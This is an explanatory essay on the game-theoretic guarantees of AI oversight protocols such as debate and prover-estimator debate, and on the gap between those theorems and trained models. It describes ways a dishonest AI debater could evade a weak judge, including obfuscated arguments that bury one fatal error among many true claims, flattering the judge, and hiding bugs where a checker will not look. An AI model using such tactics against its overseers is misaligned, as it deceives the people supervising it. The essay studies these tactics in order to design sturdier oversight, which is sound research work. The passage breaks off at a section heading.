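# What game-theoretic guarantees of AI oversight protocols promise, and what training still has to supply

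## Oversight protocols as games

An oversight protocol sets rules and rewards for an exchange between AI systems so that a weaker judge can reward correct answers, even to questions the judge could not settle alone. The best-known kind is debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a human picks the winner. Work on these protocols is part of scalable oversight, the effort to supervise AI systems on tasks too complex for their supervisors to check directly. Researchers often describe a protocol as a game, in the sense of game theory, and prove under stated assumptions that honest play does well in it.

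Oversight protocols address a problem in how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a person or a program scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Scoring errors therefore affect what the model learns. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) arranges tasks by how hard they are to score. A person can demonstrate some tasks, and can judge others without being able to do them, such as a simulated robot's backflip. Answers whose flaws are too subtle for the judge to notice are harder still to score. Developers could also train a system to point out flaws, but the judge may be unable to tell whether a claimed flaw is real or whether the reply to it is correct.

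*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. The agent makes many decisions, each with several plausible options, and its instructions leave out some of the rules it should follow. It could compute hundreds of statistics on different subgroups and build the paper around the most surprising one. Even an expert would struggle to detect this from the finished paper, and a judge who rewards the paper trains the agent to do it again.

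The solution is to reward a second system for finding errors in the first one's answer. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One system writes a large change to a codebase and the other reviews it. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The coder defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer disputes one step, claiming that a library call behaves differently than the coder says. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the version running in production does not match it. The judge can then reward the right side by looking up that one small fact, without having read the code.

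Debate works only if faults are easier to expose than to hide. Irving and colleagues make this the central claim of debate, and they consider it an empirical question whether the claim holds in any particular setting.

### Players, strategies and rewards

In mathematics, a game consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. By convention, the system that gives and defends an answer is called Alice, and the one that looks for faults in it is called Bob. The judge is a trusted but limited human or model whose verdict determines the rewards.

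In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' version, the game starts with a question drawn at random from a distribution. Alice claims that the answer is yes or no, she and Bob exchange messages, and a verification procedure turns the exchange into a number between −1 and 1. Alice receives that number and Bob receives its negative. The verification procedure includes the judge's verdicts and the rest of the rules, and the judge is not a player. For a debate between language models, the rules might be a set of prompts and the software around them.

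Other designs make the judge a player. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) studies prover-verifier games, in which the judge, called the verifier, is a neural network that learns its strategy from labelled examples while the provers learn theirs. *The Oversight Game* (2025) models a game between a human and a single AI agent.

A strategy is a complete plan of what a player does in every situation the game could reach. In chess, "open with the king's pawn" is only a move, while a strategy would also include a reply to every position that might follow. A trained model's strategy is its policy, which its parameters determine. They fix the probability of each possible next message after any exchange, including exchanges that never came up in training. Hammond and Adam-Day therefore treat a player's strategy as a list of parameter values, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues give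 all the language models of a given architecture and size as an example of a strategy set.

Training sets Alice's strategy before the debate starts, by arriving at one set of parameters out of an enormous number. This also changes how to read the payoffs. *Game Theory Basics I* (Nachbar, 2023) explains that payoffs in economics usually encode what a decision-maker would pick, while in evolutionary biology the strategies can be variants of a gene and the payoffs expected numbers of offspring. Training is closer to the biological case, because the updates push the reward upward and nothing in the mathematics requires the model to want it.

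### The vocabulary of guarantees

Rock-Paper-Scissors, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, is enough to illustrate most of the terms.

A *best response* is a strategy that earns the most against a given strategy of the other player. Suppose the opponent throws rock a sixth of the time, paper a third and scissors half. As Nachbar calculates, rock and scissors then each earn 1/6 on average, while paper loses 1/3. Rock and scissors are both best responses, and so is any mixture of the two. Ties like this matter a good deal in oversight games.

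A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, each a best response to the others. Rock-Paper-Scissors has exactly one, in which both players randomise evenly among the three moves. Other games have several. In one of Nachbar's examples, each of two suspects does best to stay silent if the other stays silent and to confess if the other confesses. It is an equilibrium for both to stay silent and also for both to confess, although each is worse off if both confess. (A third equilibrium involves randomising.) In such a game, an observer who knows only that the players are in equilibrium does not know which equilibrium they are in.

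In a *zero-sum game*, such as Rock-Paper-Scissors, one player's gain equals the other's loss. Every finite two-player zero-sum game has a *value*, the payoff that each side can secure against best play by the other. A *guaranteeing strategy* secures a stated payoff whatever the opponent does. For example, playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability guarantees an average payoff of 0, which is the game's value.

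A *dominant strategy* is a best response to every strategy of the opponent. The usual example is defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With Nachbar's payoffs, a player who defects earns 6 instead of 4 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects, so the player doesn't need to guess what the other will do. A dominant strategy is *weakly* dominant if it only ties with another strategy against some of the opponent's strategies.

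A strategy that guarantees a payoff is not necessarily dominant, because another strategy may do better against some opponents. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, the even mixture guarantees an expected payoff of 0, but it still earns only 0 against someone who always throws rock, while paper earns 1.

All of this assumes that the players choose their strategies without seeing each other's. A *Stackelberg equilibrium* is the outcome when a leader commits to a strategy first and a follower then plays a best response to it. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) traces the name to Heinrich von Stackelberg, who took an older model in which two firms choose their output at the same time and let one of them go first. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, a leader who commits to rock loses every time, because the follower plays paper. The leader's best commitment is to play each move with probability one third.

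The last two terms describe a protocol, not a player. *Completeness* means that a player defending a true claim can win, and *soundness* means that a false claim can be defeated. Suppose a prover wants a verifier to accept that a piece of code meets its specification. In the formal definition that Hammond and Adam-Day use, completeness means that if the code meets the specification, the verifier accepts with probability at least 1 − ε_c when the prover plays as intended. Soundness means that if the code does not meet the specification, the verifier rejects with probability at least 1 − ε_s whatever strategy the prover uses. The two error rates must add up to less than 1. This condition is weaker than it may look, but it excludes a verifier who ignores the evidence. A verifier who accepts everything has ε_c = 0 and ε_s = 1, and one who flips a coin has ε_c = ε_s = 1/2, so both sums are exactly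 1.

### The checking game

A small game shows how these ideas differ. Alice answers a question honestly or lies, and Bob either checks her answer or skips the check. Alice gets +1 for an honest answer whether or not Bob checks. If she lies, she gets −1 if Bob checks and +1 if he doesn't, because the judge cannot tell an unchecked lie from an honest answer. Bob's payoff is the negative of Alice's. Each cell of the table gives Alice's payoff first and Bob's second.

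| | Bob checks | Bob skips |
|---|---|---|
| Alice is honest | +1, −1 | +1, −1 |
| Alice lies | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

Honesty is weakly dominant for Alice because she earns more by being honest than by lying if Bob checks, and the same either way if he skips. Checking is weakly dominant for Bob because he earns more by checking than by skipping if Alice lies, and the same either way if she is honest.

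To find the Nash equilibria, let Alice lie with probability *p* and Bob check with probability *c*. Alice gets 1 unless she lies and Bob checks, in which case she gets −1. Her average payoff is therefore 1 − 2*pc*, and Bob's is −1 + 2*pc*. If *p* is above zero, Bob's only best response is to check every time. But then Alice's only best response is never to lie, which contradicts *p* being above zero. So Alice is always honest in every equilibrium.

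Suppose that *p* is zero. Bob earns −1 whatever he does, so every value of *c* is a best response for him, and honesty is a best response for Alice to every value of *c*. The equilibria therefore form a line along which Alice is always honest and Bob's checking rate ranges from never to always. By definition, "honest, never check" is as much an equilibrium as the others, even though Alice has no reason to prefer honesty to lying if Bob never checks.

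The value of the game is +1 to Alice and −1 to Bob. Alice guarantees herself +1 by being honest. Bob's guarantee is trivial because −1 is the worst payoff in the table, so any strategy secures it, including the useless one.

The equilibria change again if one player commits first. If Alice leads and commits to any chance of lying, Bob checks and her payoff falls, so her only optimal commitment is honesty. If Bob leads and commits to skipping, lying is one of Alice's best responses. Bob then gets −1, but he would also get −1 by committing to check, because Alice would then be honest. So "lie, skip" is a Stackelberg equilibrium with Bob as leader, although it is not a Nash equilibrium.

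The equilibrium without checks depends on Alice earning exactly the same payoff from an honest answer as from an undetected lie. If an undetected lie earned her +2 (and Bob −2), she would still be honest in every Nash equilibrium, but Bob would have to check at least a third of the time.

Economists and arms-control researchers have long studied a similar game. In the simplest inspection game, as *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) presents it, an inspectee who complies gets 0, one who violates the rules gets 2 if not inspected and −1 if inspected, and the inspector loses 1 by inspecting an inspectee who complied. In the only equilibrium, the inspectee breaks the rules a quarter of the time and the inspector inspects two thirds of the time. The checking game has no such equilibrium because a lie never pays more than honesty and a check costs Bob nothing. It also assumes that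 a check always finds the lie. Real protocols may meet none of these three conditions.

### From a theorem to a trained model

A theorem about an oversight protocol states that certain strategies exist. It might establish that among all models of a certain size there is an honest Alice who wins, or a Bob who can beat any lying Alice. Training produces one policy for each player through many small updates, each based on a sample of games against the current opponent. The existence of a good strategy doesn't ensure that training will find it. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) notes the same gap in debate-based safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe to use), where success in the debate implies honesty only with further assumptions about training and deployment.

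A theorem's implications for the trained model depend on what it guarantees, which equilibria it covers, and whether the learning process reaches an equilibrium and stays near it. "Honesty wins against every opponent", "honesty is a best response to every opponent" and "honesty is part of an equilibrium" are claims of different strength. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count a protocol as a success if every equilibrium of its game leads Alice to answer almost all questions correctly, a stronger condition than the existence of one good equilibrium. Irving and colleagues separated the question of equilibria from the question of learning from the start, listing one hope that both agents try to tell the truth in all Nash equilibria, and another that some version of gradient descent, the standard method of small updates, can find approximate equilibria at all.

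The first two steps go about as well as one could hope in the checking game, where honesty is weakly dominant and every Nash equilibrium is honest. A developer who trained an Alice and a Bob on those payoffs would still have to find out whether Alice had become honest, how often Bob checked, and how well Bob could still check if he had never needed to.

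## What the complexity theorems about debate assume

The first theorem about AI debate comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. It describes what a weak judge could learn by watching two perfect players. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that complexity theorists were already studying arguments between two all-powerful players in 1981. More recent theorems limit the honest player's computing time, so they cover fewer problems.

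### The debate game

In the game Irving and colleagues proposed, two AI agents see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. The agents then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, and each agent tries to maximise its probability of winning. Once training is over, the developer can stop after the opening answers and skip the debate.

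Suppose a judge asks where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she should lose, because Bali was already enough to refute Alaska.

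The full case for a destination is a tree of all the possible arguments and replies, which is too large for any judge to read. A debate follows one path through the tree. If both players always make the best available move, that path is evidence about the rest of the tree, because a player with a better branch would have taken it. Similarly, a novice who can't judge a professional's move in Go can watch two strong players finish the game and count the score.

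### Debate and PSPACE

To turn this intuition into a theorem, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm, H, which reads text and outputs true or false. H runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the text's length.

On its own, H can settle the problems in the class P. If an agent may hand H a piece of evidence, H can also settle questions of the form "there is an *x* that H accepts". These make up the class NP, and Sudoku is a familiar example, since a completed grid is easy to check even when it was hard to find. Now let Bob reply to Alice's evidence. She picks *x* to make H accept and he picks *y* to make H reject, so Alice can win exactly when there is an *x* such that for every *y*, H accepts. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every":

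∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

Here *q* is the question, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". The formula is true if Alice has an opening move such that, for every reply, she has a next move, and so on until H accepts.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the length of the question, even if it runs for an exponentially long time. It includes some very hard problems, such as perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves, and simulating a physical system over exponentially many steps, provided that the system's state fits in that memory. Theorem 1 of Irving and colleagues states that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate with polynomially many turns solves the problem.

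The proof is short because it relies mainly on a textbook result, that every problem in PSPACE can be written as the alternating formula above, with a polynomial-time H and polynomially many turns. Alice makes the "there is" choices, Bob makes the "for every" choices, and H determines the winner. If the formula is true, Alice has a guaranteeing strategy, meaning one that wins against every Bob. If it is false, Bob has a strategy that wins against every Alice. The value of the game therefore gives the answer to the question.

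Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem by counting prime numbers. In a small version, Alice claims that there are 7 primes up to 16, when there are really 6 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She must split her claim in two, so she says that 4 of the primes lie between 1 and 8 and 3 between 9 and 16. Bob knows that the upper half contains only 2, so he points to it. Alice splits her 3 into 1 for 9–12 and 2 for 13–16. Bob points to 13–16, which contains only one prime. Alice claims one prime in 13–14 and one in 15–16, Bob points to 15–16, and Alice has to claim that 15 is prime. The judge checks only that number, finds that it is 3 × 5, and Bob wins.

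Alice could have put the error somewhere else, but two halves that add up to a wrong total can't both be right. If she had started with 6, she could have answered every challenge correctly, and Bob could not have won.

The range up to 16, or 2⁴, took four halvings. A claim about the primes up to 2⁴⁰, about 1.1 trillion, takes forty, so the judge does forty additions and tests one number. The players' work doesn't shrink as much, because Bob has to know the true counts to see which half is wrong. For numbers of *n* bits, the best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps. That is about a million steps for 40 bits, which is easy, but about 10³⁰ for 200 bits, which is out of reach. The judge would still need only 200 halvings and one test.

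### What the theorem takes for granted

Theorem 1 assumes that the players have unlimited computing power and play optimally, and that the judge has limited computing power but never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call the complexity results "analogies only" and don't expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. They take the analogy to show that, in principle, supervision need not limit an AI system's performance.

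Human judges make mistakes. For example, people tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, which is called belief bias. Irving and colleagues think that above some threshold of judging ability, only the players' abilities would limit debate, but they leave open whether people meet that threshold.

"AI safety via debate" also reports a small experiment with an unreliable judge, a neural network trained to recognise handwritten digits from six randomly chosen pixels. On its own, the judge was 59.4% accurate. In the debates, an honest player and a liar each named a digit, then took turns revealing six pixels in total to the judge. Both players were search programs that tried thousands of continuations before each move, so they approximated optimal play without any training. The honest player won on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels, the judge's accuracy alone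 was 48.2% and the honest player won 85.2% of the time. When the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance, the honest player's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Debate helped a lot, but even in the best setting the liar won on about one image in nine. Most of those wins came from passing off another digit as an 8 or a 9, so strong play also exploited the judge's weaknesses.

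*Debate Minus Factored Cognition* raises a different objection, that the judge has to treat claims about large computations as true until an opponent disproves them. This amounts to assuming that at least one debater is honest. In the prime-counting game, for example, the judge accepts "4 primes between 1 and 8" without counting them, only because Bob didn't challenge it. The essay argues that if the judge instead weighs each claim on its merits, the natural conclusion is that debate reaches NP and not necessarily PSPACE.

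Optimal play is also a demanding condition. Suppose Alice lies about the primes up to 2⁴⁰. If Bob picks the wrong half even once, Alice can answer truthfully for the rest of the debate and win. If Bob chooses correctly 99% of the time and his errors are independent, he has only about a 67% chance of getting all forty turns right. Irving and colleagues accept that no practical system will play optimally. They hope that near an equilibrium both agents still try to be honest but miss some arguments, though they call this hope "far from a solid argument".

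The paper also gives no proof for the hopes about honest Nash equilibria and gradient descent described in the previous section, or for the hope that debaters at equilibrium are about as capable as AI systems trained without safety measures.

Theorem 1 doesn't establish any of this. It shows that the right side wins, whereas the hope about Nash equilibria is that neither agent takes the wrong side. In the game used for its proof, Alice always argues for yes and Bob for no, so one of them is always on the wrong side. That player loses to optimal play whatever they do, and so has no incentive to make honest moves.

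### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) described a problem that the assumption of unlimited computing power had hidden. Their team had people debate physics questions in front of human judges, and changed the rules whenever dishonest debaters found a way to exploit them. For example, they added cross-examination to stop debaters from changing what an ambiguous word meant halfway through. But they found no rule that stopped dishonest debaters from making what they called an obfuscated argument, a long argument containing a fatal error that nobody could find.

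Their example is RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. Fast tests can show that a number is composite (not prime) without finding its factors, so both debaters know that RSA-2048 is composite, but nobody knows how to factor it in a reasonable amount of time. Alice nevertheless claims that it is prime. She picks some number X and makes two claims: that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X, and that it has none above X.

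Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but if he could reliably tell which one, he could repeat the process on smaller and smaller ranges and factor the number. In the prime-counting game he could count the primes, so he always knew which half to challenge, but here he has to guess. If Alice divides the possible factors into a million ranges and claims that each is empty, at most two of her claims are false, and a judge who checks one at random will almost certainly find it to be true. This problem doesn't arise in Theorem 1, because an unlimited Bob would factor the number and point to the right range.

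Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe from logic for defending a false claim F. Alice picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and claims both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is false, the first claim is false, and if A is true, the second is false because F is false. She can then split each claim in a similar way, which gives four claims with exactly one falsehood among them. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, and only one is false. If neither debater knows which of the chosen statements are true, neither knows which claim is false.

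The judge can't distrust every long argument in which nobody can find an error, because many honest arguments look the same. A dishonest Bob can respond to a correct proof by saying that it must contain a mistake but that he doesn't know where. Almost every step of a dishonest argument is correct too, so the judge can tell it from an honest one only by checking enough steps to find a rare error, and a judge who could check that many wouldn't need the debate.

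Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example itself would defeat debate. An honest debater might persuade the judge that checking a proof of a primality test is much easier than factoring, so failing to find a mistake in that proof is good evidence that there isn't one. The physics questions worried them more because, as far as they could tell, they could construct a convincing obfuscated argument for every question they were studying. However, they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors.

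They conclude that if the honest debater has limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only what that debater could verify with the same resources. The class of problems that debate can settle then shrinks from PSPACE to MA. MA is roughly the class of problems for which someone can supply evidence of manageable length that a fast checker using random numbers can verify. In the checking game from the previous section, Bob's check always exposed a lie and took him no effort. When Alice makes an obfuscated argument, Bob may know that she is lying and still have no check he can make.

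### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) limits the honest player's running time but not the opponent's. "Doubly efficient" means that both the honest player and the judge can finish their work in a reasonable amount of time.

The theorems represent human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers a yes-or-no question in one step. Li and colleagues use a similar model in their 2026 protocol. The players can also consult the oracle, and their access to it represents a trained model's ability to predict what a person would say. Only the judge's questions take human time.

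The debate is about the result of a procedure that everyone knows in advance. In one of the paper's examples, a researcher wants a meta-analysis of whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions are to search the literature, drop studies with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that meet certain criteria, and run the statistics. Deciding whether a flaw is clear takes human judgement, and checking every such decision would be a lot of work for a person.

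Suppose the procedure takes T steps and Alice claims that its answer is yes. In the simplest protocol, Alice writes out all T steps, Bob names one that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the answer is yes, Alice can run the procedure once and write down what happened, and no challenge from Bob will succeed. If the answer is no, any record that ends in yes contains at least one wrong step, and Bob can run the procedure himself to find it and name it.

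The theorem for this protocol states that the honest player always wins, against any opponent, using time proportional to T log T. The judge makes a constant number of oracle queries, however large T is. The protocol relies on cross-examination, which here means that the judge can read selected parts of the record and the participants can question copies of a player that don't communicate with each other. A version without cross-examination uses repeated halving, as in the prime-counting game, and takes more of the judge's time for procedures that need a lot of memory.

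People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so the paper also has a version in which the oracle's answers are random. Irving and colleagues had left a similar problem open. In a simulation with random noise, a dishonest Alice could choose the noise so that every step looked plausible but the final result was extremely unlikely.

The 2023 protocol takes this choice away from her. Alice states a probability, for example that a person would find a clear flaw in a certain study three quarters of the time. Alice and Bob each contribute a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two and drop the whole-number part, and the record lists the study as flawed if the result is at most 0.75. As long as one of them really chose at random, the other can't influence the outcome. Bob can dispute any of Alice's probabilities, in which case the judge puts the question to human raters and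 checks whether their answers match her probability closely enough.

In this version, the player on the correct side wins with probability at least 3/5, and repeating the debate and taking the majority result makes the outcome more reliable. The theorem also assumes that the procedure is robust to small errors, meaning that if the probability of each human answer shifts by a small amount, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most K times that amount. The number of human answers grows with K², so the protocol saves human effort only if K is much smaller than the square root of T.

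The protocol's sample size is constant only in the sense that it doesn't grow with the length of the argument. Even when K is 1, it comes to about 20 million human answers for a single disputed step. Constants in proofs like this are often far from the best possible, and the computer-checked version uses different ones.

The protocol limits the honest player's time, but it requires a complete written argument. A person must be able to check each step, and the whole argument must be short enough for a model to write out. Alice can't start from "RSA-2048 has no factor below X", because no person could check that in one step, and a search that supported it would be far too long to write. This requirement excludes obfuscated arguments, but it also excludes any true conclusion that a model reached by a shortcut and can't justify at a feasible length. Theorem 1 covers the prime count for 200-bit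 numbers, but nobody could write out the computation using the methods Irving and colleagues cite.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues ended their 2023 paper by asking for a protocol in which the honest player always has an efficient strategy and no complete human-checkable record is needed. Prover-estimator debate, discussed in its own section below, is one attempt at such a protocol. They also suspected that it was too much to assume that the players can predict human judgements very accurately on any question.

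### How much of the debate a judge has to read

In February 2026, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, asked how many bits of the input and the debate transcript a judge must read to reach the right verdict. For a question of *n* bits, the answer is on the order of log *n*, and this holds for essentially every problem that debate can solve at all. (The exact class is PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with some extra advice that may depend on the length of the question but not on its content.)

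In an ordinary debate, the judge reads the transcript and computes a verdict. In the proof, Alice adds that computation to the debate as a circuit, giving the value of every logic gate, and Bob points to one gate that he says is wrong. The judge reads only Bob's pointer, the gate's value and its two inputs, which takes log₂ *m* + 3 bits for a circuit with *m* gates. No protocol can do much better if the answer depends on every bit of the question, because the verdict of a judge who reads only *k* bits, choosing each based on the earlier ones, can depend on at most 2^*k* positions in total.

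The paper gives the example of a question one million bits long, for which the judge would need around 20 queries. That is about the base-2 logarithm of a million, so it's close to the minimum. If the judge's circuit had a trillion gates, the formula would give about 43 queries, which is still very few.

But the players in this theorem also have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which gate to point to, just as he always knew which half of the primes to challenge. The paper lists debaters with limited computing power and judges who are themselves opaque language models as open problems. The theorem shows that reading time need not be an obstacle to debate, but it doesn't apply when Bob can't find the error.

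### From a guaranteed payoff to self-play

The 2023 paper also restates doubly-efficient debate as a family of zero-sum games, one for each question. A strategy is any program that can play. Alice's payoff is the probability that the judge accepts her claim, and Bob's is 1 minus that probability. The payoffs add up to 1 instead of 0, but this doesn't change how either player should play. In the version with random human answers, the player whose side is correct (Alice if the answer is yes, Bob if it is no) has a strategy with a limited running time that secures a payoff of at least 3/5 against every strategy the opponent could use.

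Brown-Cohen and colleagues take this to justify training models by self-play, in which the models learn by playing the debate game against each other. They reason that whoever argues for the correct answer can expect the larger payoff, even with limited running time. This removes the serious worry that no real system could carry out the winning strategy in Theorem 1.

But training still has to find that strategy. If the correct answer is no and the current Bob is bad at finding errors, a false yes wins and training reinforces it.

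The paper's plan for using the trained models also depends on Bob. The models still debate, but no person takes part, and the user trusts Alice's output unless Bob points out a flaw. If training has left Bob unable to find Alice's errors, his silence isn't evidence that her output is correct.

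## Beating every opponent, dominance and equilibrium

Theorems about oversight protocols differ in how they compare honest play with its possible opponents. One theorem may state that a single honest strategy beats every opponent, and another only that every dishonest strategy loses to some opponent. Most of the results fit one of four statements. For Bob, "honest" means following the strategy the protocol prescribes for him.

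| Name | Statement |
|---|---|
| Guarantee | There is one honest strategy that wins against every opponent. |
| Dominance | Against every opponent, honesty earns at least as much as any other strategy. |
| Reply | For every dishonest opponent there is a strategy that wins, possibly a different one each time. |
| Equilibrium | Against an honest opponent, honesty earns at least as much as any other strategy. |

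"Winning" here means securing whatever payoff the theorem names, such as a better than even chance of a favourable verdict.

The theorems on doubly-efficient debate that Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved in 2023 give a guarantee to whichever player is on the correct side. Prover-estimator debate, covered in its own section below, gives a guarantee only to Alice. For every strategy Alice could use, Bob has a strategy that keeps her payoff down, but his strategy depends on hers.

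### Which statement implies which

A guarantee implies a reply, because a strategy that beats every opponent beats each of them. The reverse fails in a variant of the checking game where Alice writes a program with two functions and may hide a bug in one of them, and Bob has time to test only one. Bob has a reply to either bug, which is to test the function that contains it. But he has no strategy that is guaranteed to find the bug, because neither test covers both functions. If he picks a function by tossing a coin, he is guaranteed only a 50% chance of catching the bug, whichever function it is in.

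As in Rock-Paper-Scissors, a strategy with a guarantee isn't necessarily dominant. Bob could do better than the coin toss against an Alice who always puts the bug in the first function. The exception is a strategy that is certain to win against every opponent, because no other strategy can do better against any of them. Honesty is therefore weakly dominant for the player on the correct side in the version of doubly-efficient debate where human answers never vary. In the version with random human answers, the theorem guarantees only a 3/5 chance of winning, so dominance doesn't follow.

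A guarantee of that kind also doesn't make it an equilibrium for both debaters to be honest. Suppose an honest Alice wins 60% of debates against any Bob. If she flatters the judge instead, she wins 80% against an honest Bob but only 20% against a Bob who points out the flattery. Honesty guarantees her a higher win rate, but if Bob is honest, she gains by switching to flattery.

Honesty can be a dominant strategy even when it gives a player no advantage. If the judge ignores the debate and tosses a coin, every strategy wins half the time against every opponent. Honesty is then weakly dominant, but an honest player has no way to beat a liar more often than that.

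If honesty is dominant for both players, it is also an equilibrium, because it is a best response to every opponent, including an honest one. But honesty can be an equilibrium without being dominant. For example, suppose a developer pays two reviewers of a flawed program only when their verdicts match. If one reviewer honestly rejects the program, the other does best by rejecting it too, so honesty is an equilibrium. It isn't dominant, because a reviewer paired with someone who approves everything does best by approving the program.

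Even if Bob has a reply that would catch each bug, the prescribed strategies don't have to be an equilibrium either. In the game with two functions, suppose an undetected bug earns Alice more than a correct program, and the protocol tells Bob always to test the first function. Bob could still find any given bug by testing the function that contains it, but Alice's best response to his prescribed strategy is to hide a bug in the second function.

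Theorems also differ in whether they hold for every question or only on average. In prover-estimator debate, the guarantee about the reply holds on average over a distribution of questions. Alice could do well by that standard if she gave wrong answers only about one rarely discussed drug, yet she would still mislead everyone who asked about it.

### The 2026 protocol

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol meant to replace the reply with a stronger guarantee that holds on each question separately. Their running example is the AI agent doing a research project in social science. Suppose the agent's paper claims that a statistical assumption is justified, and suppose the judge would believe this if more than half of the published papers on the subject were correct and supported it. Each subclaim is then about one of those published papers.

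The debate goes as follows:

1. Alice states her answer, splits the question into *q* subclaims and answers each of them. A rule that everyone agreed on beforehand combines these answers. If the result differs from the answer she gave, she loses.
2. Bob calculates how fragile the split is, meaning how easily errors in the subclaims could overturn the conclusion. If the fragility exceeds a limit, ρ, that the developer set in advance, Alice loses.
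3. Otherwise, Bob picks one subclaim at random, using probabilities that come out of the same calculation. Alice now has to defend her answer to this subclaim, and she splits it in the same way.
4. After *d* rounds, the judge answers the remaining question directly. Alice wins if her answer matches the judge's, and Bob wins if it doesn't.

Bob's calculation in the second step depends only on the agreed rule and Alice's stated answers, so anyone can repeat it. He therefore can't win by calling a sturdy argument fragile.

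The theorems assume that the rule always combines correct answers to the subclaims into the correct answer to the question, and Li and colleagues rely on human judgement to check that a split has this property. If most of the published papers relied on the same faulty dataset and nobody knew it, both players could follow the protocol perfectly and still reach a false conclusion.

### Measuring how fragile an argument is

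Suppose there are 600 papers, and Alice says that 400 of them support the assumption and concludes that most do. If her conclusion is false, no more than 300 really support it, so she must be wrong about at least 100 of the 400. Bob doesn't need to know which ones, because if he picks one of the 400 at random, the chance that he picks a false subclaim is at least 100/400, or 1/4. The fragility of this argument, ρ, is the inverse of that minimum chance, so ρ = 4.

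If Alice instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the assumption, a single error among the 50 overturns the majority. Bob's random pick might then have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding the error, and ρ = 50. To be certain of the conclusion, Bob would have to check all 50 papers.

The general measure is called fractional block sensitivity, and it comes from the study of how many bits of an input an algorithm must read. A *sensitive block* is a set of subclaims whose answers, if all of them were reversed together, would reverse the conclusion. With 400 supporting papers out of 600, any 100 of the 400 form a sensitive block. To find the fragility, Bob gives each subclaim *i* a weight *t*ᵢ of zero or more and solves this problem:

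minimise *t*₁ + *t*₂ + … + *t*_q, such that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1.

The smallest possible total is ρ, and Bob picks subclaim *i* with probability *t*ᵢ/ρ. In the example, he gives each of the 400 papers a weight of 1/100 and the other 200 a weight of zero, for a total of 4. Every sensitive block contains at least 100 of the 400 papers, so its weights add up to at least 1.

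The same number also solves Alice's problem of how to lie with the least chance of being caught. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the problem as maximizing the total weight on the sensitive blocks, where the blocks containing any one subclaim can weigh at most 1 in total. In the debate, Alice chooses at random which set of subclaims to lie about and spreads the risk as evenly as she can. If she picks 100 of the 400 papers at random, each paper is false with probability 1/4, so Bob has a 1/4 chance of catching a lie whichever paper he checks. *Certification complexity of Boolean functions* (2026) credits Tal (2013) with showing that the two problems always have the same solution.

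This makes each round a game of hide-and-seek in which Alice hides a set of errors and Bob looks in one place. The value of the game is a 1/ρ chance that Bob finds an error, and his weights give the strategy that guarantees it. The coin toss in the game with two functions is the smallest example, with ρ = 2 because the program works only if both functions do.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this quantity stability in prover-estimator debate. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. If each paper has a 1% chance of being wrong, a conclusion drawn from 400 of 600 papers has at most a 4% chance of being wrong, even if the errors tend to coincide. For 50 of 99 papers, the risk can reach 50%. The first version of their paper defined stability through conditional probabilities, which led to an error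 in its main theorem. Chen, Li and Xun, who later co-wrote the 2026 protocol, found and fixed the error.

Some arguments are inherently fragile. If a conclusion needs all *q* of its subclaims to be true, then ρ = *q*, and Bob's sampling does no better than picking a subclaim blindly. Beth Barnes, who co-wrote the account of obfuscated arguments, raised this problem in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a blog post about the earlier protocol. She pointed out that the protocol's stability condition rules out arguments in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write mathematical subclaims as computer-checkable proofs and keep debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

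### What the protocol guarantees

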